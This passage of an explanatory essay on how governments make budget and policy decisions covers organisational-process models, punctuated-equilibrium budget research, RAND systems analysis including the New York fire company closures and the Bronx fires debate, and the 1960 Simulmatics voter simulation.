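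They also identify the model's largest gap. It divides money among departments but takes the growth of total revenue as given, so it can explain last year's police budget but cannot forecast next year's. Thompson and colleagues try to close the gap with a separate theory of how governments that cannot count on a rescue set their total spending. They assume that such governments want above all to keep services stable, which adds a purpose that the model's routines did not supply.

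### Missile sites and thermostats

Graham Allison extended the idea from budgets to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *Essence of Decision* (1971) contrasted the usual explanation, in which a government chooses the best means to its ends as one person might, with an organisational-process model, which treats a government's actions as the output of large organisations following standard procedures. A third model explained decisions by bargaining among officials. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out missile sites in the pattern they used at home and did not camouflage them, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. A planner who wanted secrecy would hardly have chosen this, but the crews were building the sites as they always had on Soviet territory, where nobody asked them to hide anything.

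Leaders still matter in Allison's account because they can decide which routine to start, but they choose from what their organisations already know how to do. Allison advised predicting that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today, which is close to the budget rule put into words.

John Steinbruner went further in *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* (1974). His cybernetic decision-maker works like a thermostat, watching a few variables and using a short list of responses to keep them within a tolerable range. It does not estimate the results of an option, whereas a satisficer still judges whether they would be good enough. It also avoids trade-offs. An optimiser decides how much of one goal to give up for another, but a cybernetic organisation splits the problem and gives each goal to a separate office.

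That works where feedback comes quickly, but much foreign policy gets none for years. For these cases Steinbruner added findings from psychology about how people protect settled beliefs. His main case was the Multilateral Force, an American proposal of the early 1960s for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Washington wanted to give its allies a share in nuclear weapons while keeping control of them. The plan's supporters in the State Department treated it as serving both aims, and kept pressing for it despite weak support in Europe until President Johnson let it drop in late 1964.

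In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond criticised Allison for assuming that organisations with simple rules behave in simple and predictable ways. This does not follow, since the imaginary housing ministry discussed earlier obeyed a one-line rule and could still swing between shortage and surplus. Bendor and Hammond also argued that routines can make an organisation more capable than its members. Fifty offices can work on fifty parts of a problem at once, so one person's limited attention need not limit the whole government. Allison had treated routines mainly as constraints, whereas March and Simon thought they also made complicated work possible.

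They also found his rational model too weak, because it neglected how each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. This makes it hard to judge between the models, because a clumsy act is evidence of routine only if a well-specified rational explanation has failed first.

### The shape of budget changes

Padgett compared budgeting rules by looking at the whole spread of budget changes, which was a better test than the correlation between one year and the next. In *Bounded Rationality in Budgetary Research* (1980), he used internal planning documents from the federal budget office for the Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson years. The documents supported his theory of serial judgment over the rules of Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky. In serial judgment, an official starts from the historical base, goes through a limited number of alternatives in order and stops at one that seems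 acceptable.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an official considers alternatives in equal steps up or down from the base, and has a 40 percent chance of stopping at each one, including the base itself. Then 40 percent of budget programs stay at the base, against about 16 percent if changes followed a bell curve with the same spread. About six programs in a thousand move ten steps or more, against roughly one in ten thousand under the bell curve. The same procedure produces both the many tiny changes and the rare enormous ones. Padgett described even "catastrophic" changes as a normal result of routine budgeting. His finding counts against the linear rules but still supports the view that officials follow a program.

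In 2005, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner developed this into a general account of government as an uneven processor of information, set out in the book *The Politics of Attention* and the article *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*. They argue that governments are short of attention, not information, because interest groups, agencies and think tanks supply more information than anyone can use.

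Jones and Baumgartner's benchmark is a government that combines many indicators into a weighted index and changes policy in proportion to it. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences tends to follow a bell curve, even if none of them does so separately. They illustrated this by drawing 10,000 random numbers for each of five indicators and combining them. Pure incrementalism also implies a bell curve, since each year's policy is last year's plus a random adjustment. If budgets grow with the economy, the curve centres on the growth rate but keeps its shape.

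On this account, real governments give a few indicators too much weight and neglect others until something forces officials to notice them. Officials had plenty of signs of trouble at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated them as irrelevant until newspapers and television showed photographs of the abuse. As a result, policy changes too little for a long time and then changes too much at once. The pair call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

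Changes in American budgets follow the pattern they expected. Across federal spending categories from 1947 to 2003, the typical program grew by about 4 percent a year after inflation, but far more changes were close to the centre or extreme than a bell curve would predict. Baumgartner (2012) extended the series to 2008 for about sixty categories. Most changes fell between −5 and +15 percent, but the largest increases were so spread out that he had to group everything above +150 percent together. Other researchers have found similar distributions in British, German and Danish budgets and in Texas school districts.

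These data rule out the simplest incremental model. They distinguish muddling along from careful calculation less well than the terms of the debate suggest, because, according to the article, both should produce a bell curve.

Jones (2003), with Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen, compared 15 data sets, including budgets, other stages of policymaking, election results and stock market returns. All had a tall peak and heavy tails, and the pattern was stronger in institutions where decisions were harder to reach. A law has to pass committees and both chambers, so pressure can build up before anything changes. But stock market returns also have heavy tails, even though buying a share requires no committee vote, so heavy tails alone cannot show that an institution is slow to act.

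### Uneven government or uneven world?

Large budget changes might also reflect large changes in what governments face. Bruce Desmarais's *Punctuated Equilibrium or Incrementalism in Policymaking* shows that heavy tails are evidence of uneven processing only if the inputs follow a bell curve, which requires their variability to stay constant.

Suppose a country's spending needs change little in nine years out of ten, with a standard deviation of 4 percent, and much more in the tenth, with a standard deviation of 30 percent. A government that followed every change exactly would raise or cut its budget by more than 40 percent about once in 55 years. A bell curve with the same overall spread would produce such a change about once in 11,000 years. The budget would therefore look highly punctuated, with long stable periods broken by sudden jumps, even though the government had processed everything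 perfectly. Averaging many indicators does not remove the problem, because many of them move together in a war or a banking crisis.

*The shape of the budget* (Cavalieri, 2025) is the widest recent European test, covering thirty countries from 1995 to 2022. Cavalieri measures shape by L-kurtosis, which is 0.123 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with sharper peaks and heavier tails. Across ten broad categories of spending, every country scored above 0.123, from 0.211 in France to 0.828 in Estonia. The largest swings in total spending were a 44 percent rise in Iceland in 2008 and a 26 percent fall in Ireland in 2011. Both happened during banking crises, and Ireland's fall came after bank rescues had raised the previous year's total. Such cases fit Desmarais's objection at least as well as a theory of neglected information.

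Cavalieri also estimated separately which factors were associated with deep cuts, ordinary years and large increases. More liberal democracies had both shallower cuts and smaller increases. In European Union members, stricter fiscal rules were associated with a reduction in the size of large increases of about 1.5 percentage points for each point on an index that runs from −1.04 to 2.72, but had no detectable effect on the deepest cuts. She takes this as evidence that oversight from Brussels makes budgets less punctuated. The results support this only for increases, and a rule that limits spending would have the same effect whether or not it improved the way a government handled information.

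Researchers also disagree about which measure to use. Constantin Kaplaner and Yves Steinebach, in *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, prefer the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, because it would measure how much of all policy change falls in a few months or years. That is closer to what the theory claims. Annual figures can also mislead because a program may grow enormously without one dramatic year. In 2024 Segal and Baumgartner found that almost 65 percent of budget changes belonged to runs of four years or more. The usual peak and tails appeared in both these runs and shorter ones, but among the runs of growth, 21 percent produced 80 percent of the total increase.

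The pandemic let researchers study how budgets respond to a sudden shock from outside government. In *The other side of chaos*, Workman and Thomas (2025) assembled 21,918 budget changes from West Virginia's 55 counties over a decade to study local spending after federal relief money arrived. They point out that a large increase can be as hard for local leaders to manage as a large cut. In Cavalieri's data, the pandemic made little difference to the size of budget changes, while the eurozone crisis pushed them down. In the introduction to the 2026 special issue that includes both papers, Baumgartner (2025) and his co-editor stress that a crisis can break up a stable policy but can also reinforce inertia.

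Researchers have begun to study the inputs more recently. At the June 2026 CAP conference, a meeting of researchers who track what governments and the media pay attention to, Herschel Thomas and Diego Romero presented a paper on whether attention in the news is also more punctuated in less democratic countries. If it is, some of the unevenness that seems to come from how those governments process information may already be present in the news they receive.

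Political support can also explain why a budget stays stable. *The Adaptive Stability of the European Union's Long-Term Budget* (2026) compares the Union's two biggest spending programs, using national contributions and receipts from 1987 to 2020. Farm spending has been steadier, which the study attributes to consistent support from major net contributors, the states that pay in more than they get back. It finds regional spending easier to reform because no major contributor has a lasting interest in preserving it. In a table of annual changes, a budget line that powerful members always defend looks the same as one that officials copy forward from habit. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out who would have objected to a change.

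## Could systems analysis tell governments what to choose?

Officials who start from last year's budget and stop at the first acceptable option may never consider a better one. After the Second World War, analysts at RAND developed systems analysis, which compares the costs and effects of different ways to reach an objective, usually with a quantitative model. In the 1960s its supporters extended it from bomber bases to the whole defence budget, and then to health, crime and fire stations.

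### From an objective to a criterion

Suppose a city's objective is to reduce deaths from heart attacks. The analyst lists alternatives, such as buying ambulances, moving the existing ones or teaching first aid, and estimates what each would cost and how many lives it would save. The city has not tried most of them, so the analyst estimates their effects with a model, such as a calculation of how soon an ambulance would arrive. The analyst then ranks the alternatives by a criterion, such as the number of lives saved for $5 million.

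Analysts usually repeat the sequence, because the results suggest new alternatives. In the late 1960s E. S. Savas, an official in New York, simulated a plan to keep some of a Brooklyn district's ambulances at a garage near where demand was highest instead of at the hospital. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) recounts that the garage did better in the simulation, which also showed that ambulances did not have to wait at hospitals at all. New York began parking them at the kerb across each district, which the original plan had not included.

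In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), the RAND economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean devoted much of their attention to the criterion an analyst uses to choose between options. An analyst can fix the budget and look for the greatest effect, or fix the effect and look for the lowest cost. Asking for "the greatest effect at the lowest cost" does not work, because the most effective option is seldom the cheapest. Ratios of effect to cost can also mislead. A $1 million clinic that saves two lives has a better ratio than a $60 million hospital that saves a hundred, but a city with $60 million and room for only one such clinic should build the hospital.

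### Where to put the bombers

RAND's best-known systems analysis began in the summer of 1951 with questions from the Air Staff, the US Air Force's headquarters staff. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) examined where to base American bombers from 1956 to 1961. They considered a base's distance from its targets, from good entry points through Soviet defences, from its supplies, and from where a Soviet attack could start. Then they worked out how these distances together affected the costs of extending the bombers' range and of supply, and the losses in the air and on the ground.

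A base near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target but was easier for Soviet bombers to reach. The team compared bases close to the Soviet Union, bases at a middle distance, and bases in the United States with refuelling either in the air or on the ground overseas. They preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and use overseas airfields only for refuelling, and the Air Force largely adopted the idea.

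An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on the criterion. Suppose $1 billion pays for 100 bombers based overseas or 80 based in the United States, where they need more tanker aircraft. A bomber can fly ten missions a month from overseas and four from home. A surprise attack would destroy 70 percent of the overseas force and 10 percent of the home force.

| Criterion | Overseas bases | US bases |
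|---|---|---|
| Missions in a month, without a surprise attack | 1,000 | 320 |
| Bombers left to strike back after a surprise attack | 30 | 72 |
| Missions in the month after a surprise attack | 300 | 288 |

Overseas bases are much better if the Air Force expects a long campaign with plenty of warning, while American bases are better if the main purpose is to be able to respond at once to a surprise attack. The two are almost equal if the war begins with a surprise attack and then lasts a month. The mission rates in the example follow an estimate that Wohlstetter and Rowen had already discussed in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (1952). They estimated that the same bombers might strike over 2.5 times as often from overseas as from home, and argued that the importance of this difference depended on how the campaign unfolded over time.

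Wohlstetter thought that his analysis answered only part of the question of overseas bases. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he replied to a general who had defended them as indispensable. He had written an article about only one of their functions, supporting the force meant to deter a nuclear attack, and had noted in it that they also had other military, political and economic roles. An ally that wanted American aircraft on its soil as a sign of commitment would have judged the bases by a different criterion.

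### Program budgeting in Washington

Robert McNamara, the president of Ford, became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and brought several RAND analysts into the Pentagon. Hitch took charge of the budget, and the economist Alain Enthoven came to run an office of systems analysis. Until then each service had drawn up its own budget under headings such as pay and equipment. The Air Force's missiles and the Navy's missile submarines served the same purpose, but no single budget showed what the country spent on it. Hitch introduced program budgeting, or the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, which grouped spending by objective and projected it several years ahead so that McNamara could compare the two weapons directly.

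President Johnson extended the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) to the civilian agencies on 25 August 1965. He announced the change at a breakfast meeting (Johnson, *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*), and in a memorandum issued the same day the White House (1965) asked agency heads to give it their personal attention. *PPBS comes to Washington* (Held, 1966) reports that Johnson called the system "revolutionary". Agencies had to define their main objectives, analyse alternative ways of reaching them and plan spending over the long term as well as for one year. They first used the system in May 1966, for a fiscal year that began fourteen months later.

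The Budget Bureau asked for three kinds of document. A program memorandum set out a major program's objectives, the alternatives and the agency's reasons for its choice. A program and financial plan listed expected outputs and costs for several years. Special studies examined particular problems in depth. Johnson's *Memorandum on the Operation of the Government-Wide Planning, Programing, and Budgeting Systems* provided for quarterly reports to the president, from early 1967, on each agency's progress.

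One early study, at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, compared ways of preventing deaths from disease and accidents. It put the cost of each death averted at about $87 for a campaign to make people wear seat belts and about $3,500 for a cervical cancer program. The seat-belt figure depended heavily on a guess about how many drivers would respond to advertising. Arthritis treatment scored nothing on this measure because arthritis disables many people but kills few. But when the analysts ranked programs by the ratio of monetary benefits to costs, arthritis came well above the cancer programs.

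Most agencies produced little work of this quality. Congress still voted money by department and account, so officials had to translate every program budget back into the old categories. In 1969 Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse published a study of sixteen agencies and found that most of them planned and budgeted much as they had before. Progress depended largely on whether the agency's head wanted the analysis. In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget, which had replaced the Budget Bureau, stopped requiring the documents. In 1973 Allen Schick blamed the system's demise on the separation of analysts from budget officers, who went on making decisions by their usual routines while the analysts wrote memoranda.

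These evaluations are good evidence that program budgeting failed to change how agencies worked, but much weaker evidence about whether systems analysis leads to better choices, since most of the agencies never used it to choose anything. The Pentagon began with advantages that a welfare department lacked: one secretary with authority over every program, analysts with a decade of practice, and effects such as range and payload that engineers could measure.

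### Moon rockets and city streets

Vice-President Hubert Humphrey was sure that the method would also work on urban problems. *The city without qualities*, McQuire's history of early urban computing, quotes a 1968 speech in which Humphrey promised that the techniques for putting a man on the moon would be exactly those needed to clean up the cities.

California had already tried something close to this in 1965, when Governor Edmund Brown hired four aerospace companies for about six months and $100,000 each. North American Aviation studied transport, Space-General studied crime, Aerojet-General studied waste, and Lockheed studied the state's handling of information. The sociologist Ida Hoos, who followed the contracts from Berkeley, found that the companies knew little about the subjects and often ended by proposing more studies and large data systems. A company that builds a rocket receives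 a specification and can test the rocket against it, but Space-General received no comparable specification for how much crime and punishment a state should have.

Los Angeles put more of its effort into data. From the late 1960s through most of the 1970s, its Community Analysis Bureau used computer databases and infrared aerial photographs to report on housing and population, Mark Vallianatos writes on Gizmodo. The bureau aimed to direct resources against poverty and urban decay. Planetizen singles out its 1974 report, *The State of the City*, which used cluster analysis. This technique groups neighbourhoods that are similar on many measurements, even if they are far apart. A map of these groups can help officials find overcrowded housing. To choose between building homes, subsidising rents and enforcing the housing code, they would also need to know what each would cost and achieve.

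### New York's fire companies

New York went furthest in using analysis to make decisions. In 1968 Mayor John Lindsay's administration and RAND agreed to set up the New York City-RAND Institute, which worked with the Fire Department until 1975. Green and Kolesar (Kolesar helped build the fire models) report that alarms rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968 while firefighting resources hardly changed. Some fire companies, each a crew with an engine or a ladder truck, were answering more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour.

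The analysts rode to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up punched cards that nobody had analysed. They also built a simulation of the fire service, because experiments with real alarms would have been dangerous. In 1967 the department had placed a new company, Engine 85, in the same Bronx firehouse as Engine 82, expecting to halve Engine 82's workload, but a year later they were the two busiest engine companies in the city. The simulation helped to explain this expensive disappointment.

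The cause was a dispatching rule, according to a RAND report that Wolfe quotes in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*. Dispatchers sent the nearest three engines and two ladder trucks if they were free, and otherwise as few as one of each. On a summer evening about half of the Bronx companies were already out, so many alarms had been getting a single engine. Once Engine 85 was in service, dispatchers sent it to rubbish fires and false alarms as a second or third engine that wasn't needed. The department responded by sending fewer companies at first to places with many false alarms, then sending more if the first companies found a serious fire.

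The larger question was how many companies the city needed and where. For this the analysts used what they called the square root law:

average travel distance = k × √(area / available companies)

The constant k depends on the pattern of streets and firehouses. If a district has four times as many companies, each covers a quarter of the area and travels about half as far. The team also timed fire trucks on the road to convert distance into time. Firefighters resisted this, and threw some of the stopwatches against the firehouse walls.

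The law can be used to forecast the effect of closing a company, but not to decide which one to close. Suppose a city has two districts of equal size, one busy and one quiet. The average travel time in each, in minutes, is 6 divided by the square root of the number of companies available there. The city has to close one company.

| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Available companies | 9 | 4 |
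| Average travel time now | 2.00 minutes | 3.00 minutes |
| Average travel time after losing one | 2.12 minutes | 3.46 minutes |
| Alarms a year | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra travel a year | about 1,210 minutes | about 460 minutes |

To give both districts similar travel times, the city should close a company in the busy district, which would still have much faster service. But to add the least delay across all alarms, it should close one in the quiet district. Kenneth Rider, a member of the project, later built a model with a setting that let managers choose how far to favour equal travel times over the lowest citywide average.

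In November 1972 the department closed six companies and permanently moved seven. The city's finances then got worse, and the mayor's office asked for more closures. By 1978 the department had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. Green and Kolesar credit the project with saving $5 million a year on a budget of $375 million. They put its cost at about $500,000 a year, less than that of one company. They also acknowledge that other considerations, some openly political, affected the closures.

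### Did the closures make the fires worse?

During the 1970s, fire and abandonment destroyed large parts of the Bronx. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their 1998 book, Wallace and Wallace (2017) blame much of this on the RAND models. The two epidemiologists, who had campaigned against the closures since the 1970s, argue that most of the closed fire companies had served poor, crowded, mainly black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods. They say that the analysts sorted the city into seven classes of hazard and took companies from areas whose response times were better than their class average. These areas had many companies because they had many fires.

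Their most serious criticism concerns how the models measured success. The models counted the time from the firehouse to the alarm box, but left out deaths, injuries, damage and the minutes between reaching the box and getting water onto the fire. The fire officers' union, UFOA, quotes a 1975 article in which the RAND team presumed that faster responses would save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Edward Ignall, one of the team, had proposed in a memo estimating how much difference a minute made by comparing the damage in past fires with the distance the first company had travelled. He listed the obstacles, including the lack of reliable records of a fire's size when the crew arrived. Wallace and Wallace complain that the closures went ahead without such an estimate.

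They also considered the travel data limited. The team had timed about 2,000 trips by fifteen units, but eleven of those units were in Lower Manhattan, and none was an engine. The modellers have the stronger case on this point. Green and Kolesar report that data from other cities later confirmed the relation between distance and travel time, and Wolfe adds that a more recent check with satellite positioning data did too. But accurate travel times do not settle Ignall's question about damage.

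The two sides traded accusations in *Management Science* in 1980. In *Rand-HUD Fire Models*, Wallace and Wallace questioned the RAND team's competence and professional responsibility. Chaiken and colleagues replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the pair had been making the same allegations for more than three years.

Wolfe is responding to *The Fires*, a 2010 book by Joe Flood that makes a similar charge. She knew John O'Hagan, the fire chief, and writes to clear his name, but she gives figures that a reader can check. She points out that the department made the decisions, and that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977. But because her count starts in 1965, it offsets the cuts of the 1970s with companies that the department had opened earlier to handle rising alarms. She is more convincing on Flood's claim, which McQuire repeats,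 that a census tract in Soundview, in the Bronx, had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. The census counted 836 housing units there in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980.

Her figures on deaths are harder to interpret. Fires killed 310 civilians in 1970, when the department had the most firefighters, and 289 in 1976, when Wallace and Wallace had projected 340. Deaths per building fire also fell slightly, from 0.0061 in 1958–1971 to 0.0054 in 1972–1978. But the charge is that weaker fire service let fires spread and empty whole blocks, which led to more fires. If that happened, deaths per fire could fall while the number of fires rose. Building fires did rise, from 47,492 in 1969 to 56,810 in 1976.

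The historian Bench Ansfield, author of *Born in Flames* (2025), offers another explanation, telling Temple University (2025) that people lit the fires "for profit", not protest. After the riots of the 1960s, a federal program made insurance available in districts that insurers had avoided, and landlords could insure buildings for far more than their value. *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of the book in Metropolitics, gives the example of Carmine Lanni, who bought a building for $5,000, insured it for more than fifty times that sum and hired a handyman to burn it with seventeen families inside, though the handyman botched the job.

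The pattern of the fires supports Ansfield. Public housing in the Bronx hardly burned, and neither did the thousands of homes that the city took over from landlords who had not paid their taxes. Public housing blocks may have been harder to burn, but that explanation fits the homes the city took over less well, because they were old private buildings. They relied on the same fire companies as their neighbours, but no owner could collect insurance on them. Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns* attributes the decline in arson after 1977 to more investigations and prosecutions, stricter checks by insurers, and a state law that let cities recover unpaid taxes from insurance payouts.

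Closures are therefore unlikely to have been the main cause of the destruction. They may still have made it worse, because a fire lit for insurance money spreads further if help comes late or in smaller numbers. Measuring how much further would require the comparison of distance and damage that Ignall proposed.

### Whose objective?

Some critics doubted that better data or models would ever be enough to determine what a government should choose. Charles Lindblom, a political economist at Yale, argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials cannot begin by ranking their objectives, because people disagree about them and often discover what they want only when they face a particular choice. He thought officials do better to compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and to correct mistakes as they go. In one of his examples, liberals and conservatives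 in Congress both supported extending old-age insurance, the liberals to strengthen public welfare and the conservatives to weaken union demands for private pensions. They might not have agreed on the policy if an analyst had insisted that they first agree on its objective.

Charles Schultze, who had run the Budget Bureau under Johnson, answered Lindblom in *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968). He accepted that bargaining would continue, but thought people would bargain better if they knew what a program achieved and what else the money could buy. Because every program had defenders and few people argued for efficiency, he thought analysts should do so as one more party to the debate. This role is smaller and more defensible than the one Johnson's announcement had suggested.

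Aaron Wildavsky, whose budget equations had described how agencies start from last year's figures, argued in *The Political Economy of Efficiency* (1966) that efficiency isn't politically neutral, because measures of benefit depend on political choices. Suppose a city values people's time at their hourly wage. A road that saves ten minutes for 1,000 drivers earning $40 an hour is worth about $6,700 a day, while a bus lane that saves ten minutes for 1,500 passengers earning $15 an hour is worth $3,750. The road ranks higher although fewer people gain, because the calculation takes the existing distribution of income for granted. Wildavsky also expected program budgeting to strengthen whoever was at the top, since only that person could trade programs off against each other.

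Enthoven and Wayne Smith, his former colleague at the Pentagon, replied in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that leaders make such judgements whether or not anyone analyses them. An open analysis at least states its assumptions, so opponents can attack them. New York's experience supports both sides. Wallace and Wallace could criticise the fire models in detail because the team had published its formulas and assumptions. But when the firefighters' union challenged the 1972 closures, a federal judge found that the city had relied solely on "neutral, nonracial, scientific, and empirical data". RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) made a weaker claim, that the changes rested partially on its analysis.

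Hoos broadened her criticism of the California contracts into a book, *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972). She thought that analysts relied on the prestige of aerospace in fields that lacked its conditions, defined problems to exclude whatever they could not count, and displaced people who knew the field. Edward Quade, a RAND mathematician, had already conceded part of this in the 1960s. He warned that every analysis is incomplete, that measures of effectiveness are approximate, and that nobody can reliably predict the future, so analysis could only sharpen the judgement of the people in charge. Hoos's complaint that analysts were ignorant of the field fits California better than the New York Fire Department, where they made an effort to learn how firefighters worked.

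Local knowledge did not guarantee that officials would act on the results. Swersey's *Improving Fire Department Productivity* describes an analysis in Trenton, New Jersey, which indicated that the city could have better protection with fewer fire companies. The mayor dropped the plan under pressure in an election year. In New York, the same institute, with some of the same analysts, designed police shifts to match the daily rise and fall in emergency calls. Senior officers never seriously considered the plans, and the police union defeated them in court.

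Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, made the most general objection in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called many social problems "wicked", meaning that people don't agree on how to define the problem, can't clearly tell when it is solved, and can't try a solution without lasting consequences. How someone explains such a problem determines the kind of solution they will look for.

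The Bronx fires fit this description closely. The RAND team treated them as a problem of deploying fire companies. Charles Kirby, the fire chief responsible for the South Bronx, wrote in 1970 that extra companies would only delay the problem, and called for better housing and sanitation. That January, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, had used the institute's alarm data in a memo to present fire as a sign of "social pathology" among poor black residents. The memo recommended a period of "benign neglect" of the issue of race. Moynihan cited some 240,000 alarms for 1969, but the fire department counted about 72,000 of those as false and only a fifth as building fires. Ansfield traces the fires to the insurance rules, which no fire chief controlled.

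Analysts could not use a model of travel times to choose among these explanations. The model could help with a narrower question within one of them, such as where to put a given number of companies once the city had decided what service it owed each district. Questions about ambulance stations, dispatching rules and refuelling stops are of this kind, and on all three the analysts found options that experienced officials had missed.

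### Budget offices and policy schools

Analysts kept their jobs after 1971 even though the paperwork of program budgeting disappeared. Several departments retained the planning and evaluation offices they had created for it. In 1975 Alice Rivlin, who had worked in the office at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, became the first director of the Congressional Budget Office, which gave Congress its own estimates of what policies would cost. From 1981 a presidential order required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. The Pentagon continued to use program budgeting, and in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended how to replace it.

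*Models, Data, and War*, a 1980 report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, described quantitative analysis as an established part of budgeting and decision-making throughout the executive branch. It found substantial merit in the case for such analysis, but criticised the foundations of the Pentagon's analyses and stressed the role of human judgement.

The city models also spread. The New York Fire Department set up its own operations research division in 1974, and the federal housing department paid for versions that other cities could use. More than forty American police departments received the institute's model for allocating patrol cars.

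Universities began to train people for this work around the time Washington gave up program budgeting. Berkeley founded a school of public policy in 1969 and chose Wildavsky as its first dean. RAND opened its own graduate school in 1970. Wildavsky taught students to calculate costs and benefits, and to work out who would have to agree before anyone could act on the results.

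## Could the electorate be simulated on a computer?

Wiener warned that social data rarely cover a long period under constant conditions. Voting data came closer than most to meeting this requirement, because the United States had a census, generations of election returns and, since 1935, regular opinion polls. On election night in 1952, a UNIVAC computer forecast Eisenhower's landslide from early returns, but its operators withheld the forecast. According to The New Atlantis' *Put Not Thy Trust in Nate Silver*, a review of Jill Lepore's history of the episode, the broadcast impressed Edward Greenfield, a New York advertising man and committed Democrat. In 1959 he founded the Simulmatics Corporation to build a computer model of American voters.

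Greenfield hired academics to design it, including the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and the psychologist Robert Abelson. In a conversation with the researcher danah boyd, Lepore explains that the firm expected a model good enough to predict votes could also predict what people would buy (Lepore and boyd (2020), in *We Don't Want the Program*).

### 480 kinds of voter

*The Simulmatics Project* (Pool and Abelson, 1961) described the model, and *Candidates, issues and strategies* (Pool, Popkin and Abelson, 1965) gave a fuller account. The team used more than 100,000 interviews from old Gallup and Roper polls and did no polling of its own. It sorted the respondents by region, type of community, income, race, religion, sex and party, which produced 480 voter types, such as white, Catholic, lower-income women in eastern cities who supported the Democrats.

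Pollsters had asked about the same subject in different words over the years, so the team also grouped the questions into 52 issue clusters, such as foreign aid or civil rights. The resulting table had 480 rows and 52 columns. Each cell held the number of people of one type who had answered questions in one cluster, and the shares for, against and undecided.

A table of that size has 24,960 cells. With 100,000 interviews, the average type had about 210 respondents, but each poll covered only a few clusters, so many cells held far fewer answers. Combining polls from different years gave larger numbers, but it meant assuming that the types kept roughly the same positions relative to one another. Rosenthal, in *Election Simulation* (1965), notes that the general level of responses changed over time, and that tests gave only "some suggestion" of a regular relation across the types.

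To simulate an election, the team needed a rule for how each type of voter would react to the campaign. It took one from research on cross-pressure, which voters experience when their loyalties conflict. Studies of earlier elections had suggested that these voters were more likely to change sides or stay at home. In 1960 the Democratic candidate, John F. Kennedy, was a Catholic, so Protestant Democrats were under cross-pressure. Protestant Republicans were not, and the team assumed they would vote as they had in 1956.

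For Protestant Democrats the rule was, in simplified form:

Kennedy's share = D × (1 − a) × (1 − 2n)

Nixon's share = (R + D × a) × (1 − 2n)

D and R are the Democratic and Republican shares of the type's vote in earlier polls, a is the share who had expressed anti-Catholic views, and n is the share who usually did not vote. The rule moves the anti-Catholic part of the Democratic vote to Nixon and doubles the number of nonvoters.

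In an invented example, earlier polls put 1,000 voters of one such type at 70 percent Democratic and 30 percent Republican. Of these voters, 25 percent are anti-Catholic and 20 percent usually don't vote. In an ordinary year, 800 would vote and the Democrat would win by 560 to 240. Under the rule, only 600 vote and a quarter of the Democratic share, or 17.5 points, moves to Nixon, so Kennedy wins by 315 to 285.

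The last step was to estimate each state's vote from its mix of types. The team estimated how many people of each type lived in the state and assumed that a type behaved the same way throughout its region. Suppose that of every 1,000 Catholic Democrats, 720 vote for Kennedy and 180 for Nixon. In a state with 300,000 of the Protestant Democrats above and 100,000 Catholic ones, Kennedy gets about 62 percent of these people's votes. In a neighbouring state with the numbers reversed, he gets 75 percent. The model includes no other differences between the two states, so a popular governor or a closed steelworks would not affect the result.

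### The fit with the 1960 result

Across 32 states outside the South, the simulated results had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual ones. Pool and Abelson stressed that the simulation used no poll data from after October 1958, two years before the election and before either party had chosen a candidate. Rosenthal, citing a letter from Pool, adds that weighting the states by their electoral votes made little difference to the fit.

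The correlation of 0.82 was a good result for such old data, and means that the model accounted for about two-thirds of the variation among those states. But a correlation measures only how closely the predicted pattern across states matched the actual one. If the model had put Kennedy ten points too high in every state, the correlation would still have been 0.82, and the forecast would have been useless in a national race that he won by less than 0.2 percentage points.

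The figure also does not show how much the cross-pressure rule contributed, since a state with many Democrats would probably have ranked high for Kennedy without it. Rosenthal points out that the rule for Protestant Republicans also favored Nixon, because it used 1956, the year of Eisenhower's second landslide, as its starting point. The comparison left out the South, where Protestant Democrats were most numerous and the cross-pressure rule had the greatest effect.

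The evidence is better for the rule's assumption that many Protestant Democrats would defect than for its doubling of non-voting. In *Stability and Change in 1960* (1961), Philip Converse and colleagues at the University of Michigan used interviews from the campaign to estimate that religion lost Kennedy 2.2 percent of the national two-party vote, with heavy losses in the South and a small gain elsewhere. The doubling of non-voting looks weaker because national turnout in 1960 was the highest for half a century, although a national figure can't show what Protestant Democrats did.

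### What the campaign learned

The firm's first client was the Democratic National Committee, for which it studied Black voters in the North. Many had left the Democrats for Eisenhower, and Greenfield hoped to use the results to persuade the party to take a stronger stand on civil rights. Lepore finds it strange that, in the year of the Greensboro lunch-counter sit-ins, the firm wrote a FORTRAN program to find out what Black Americans wanted.

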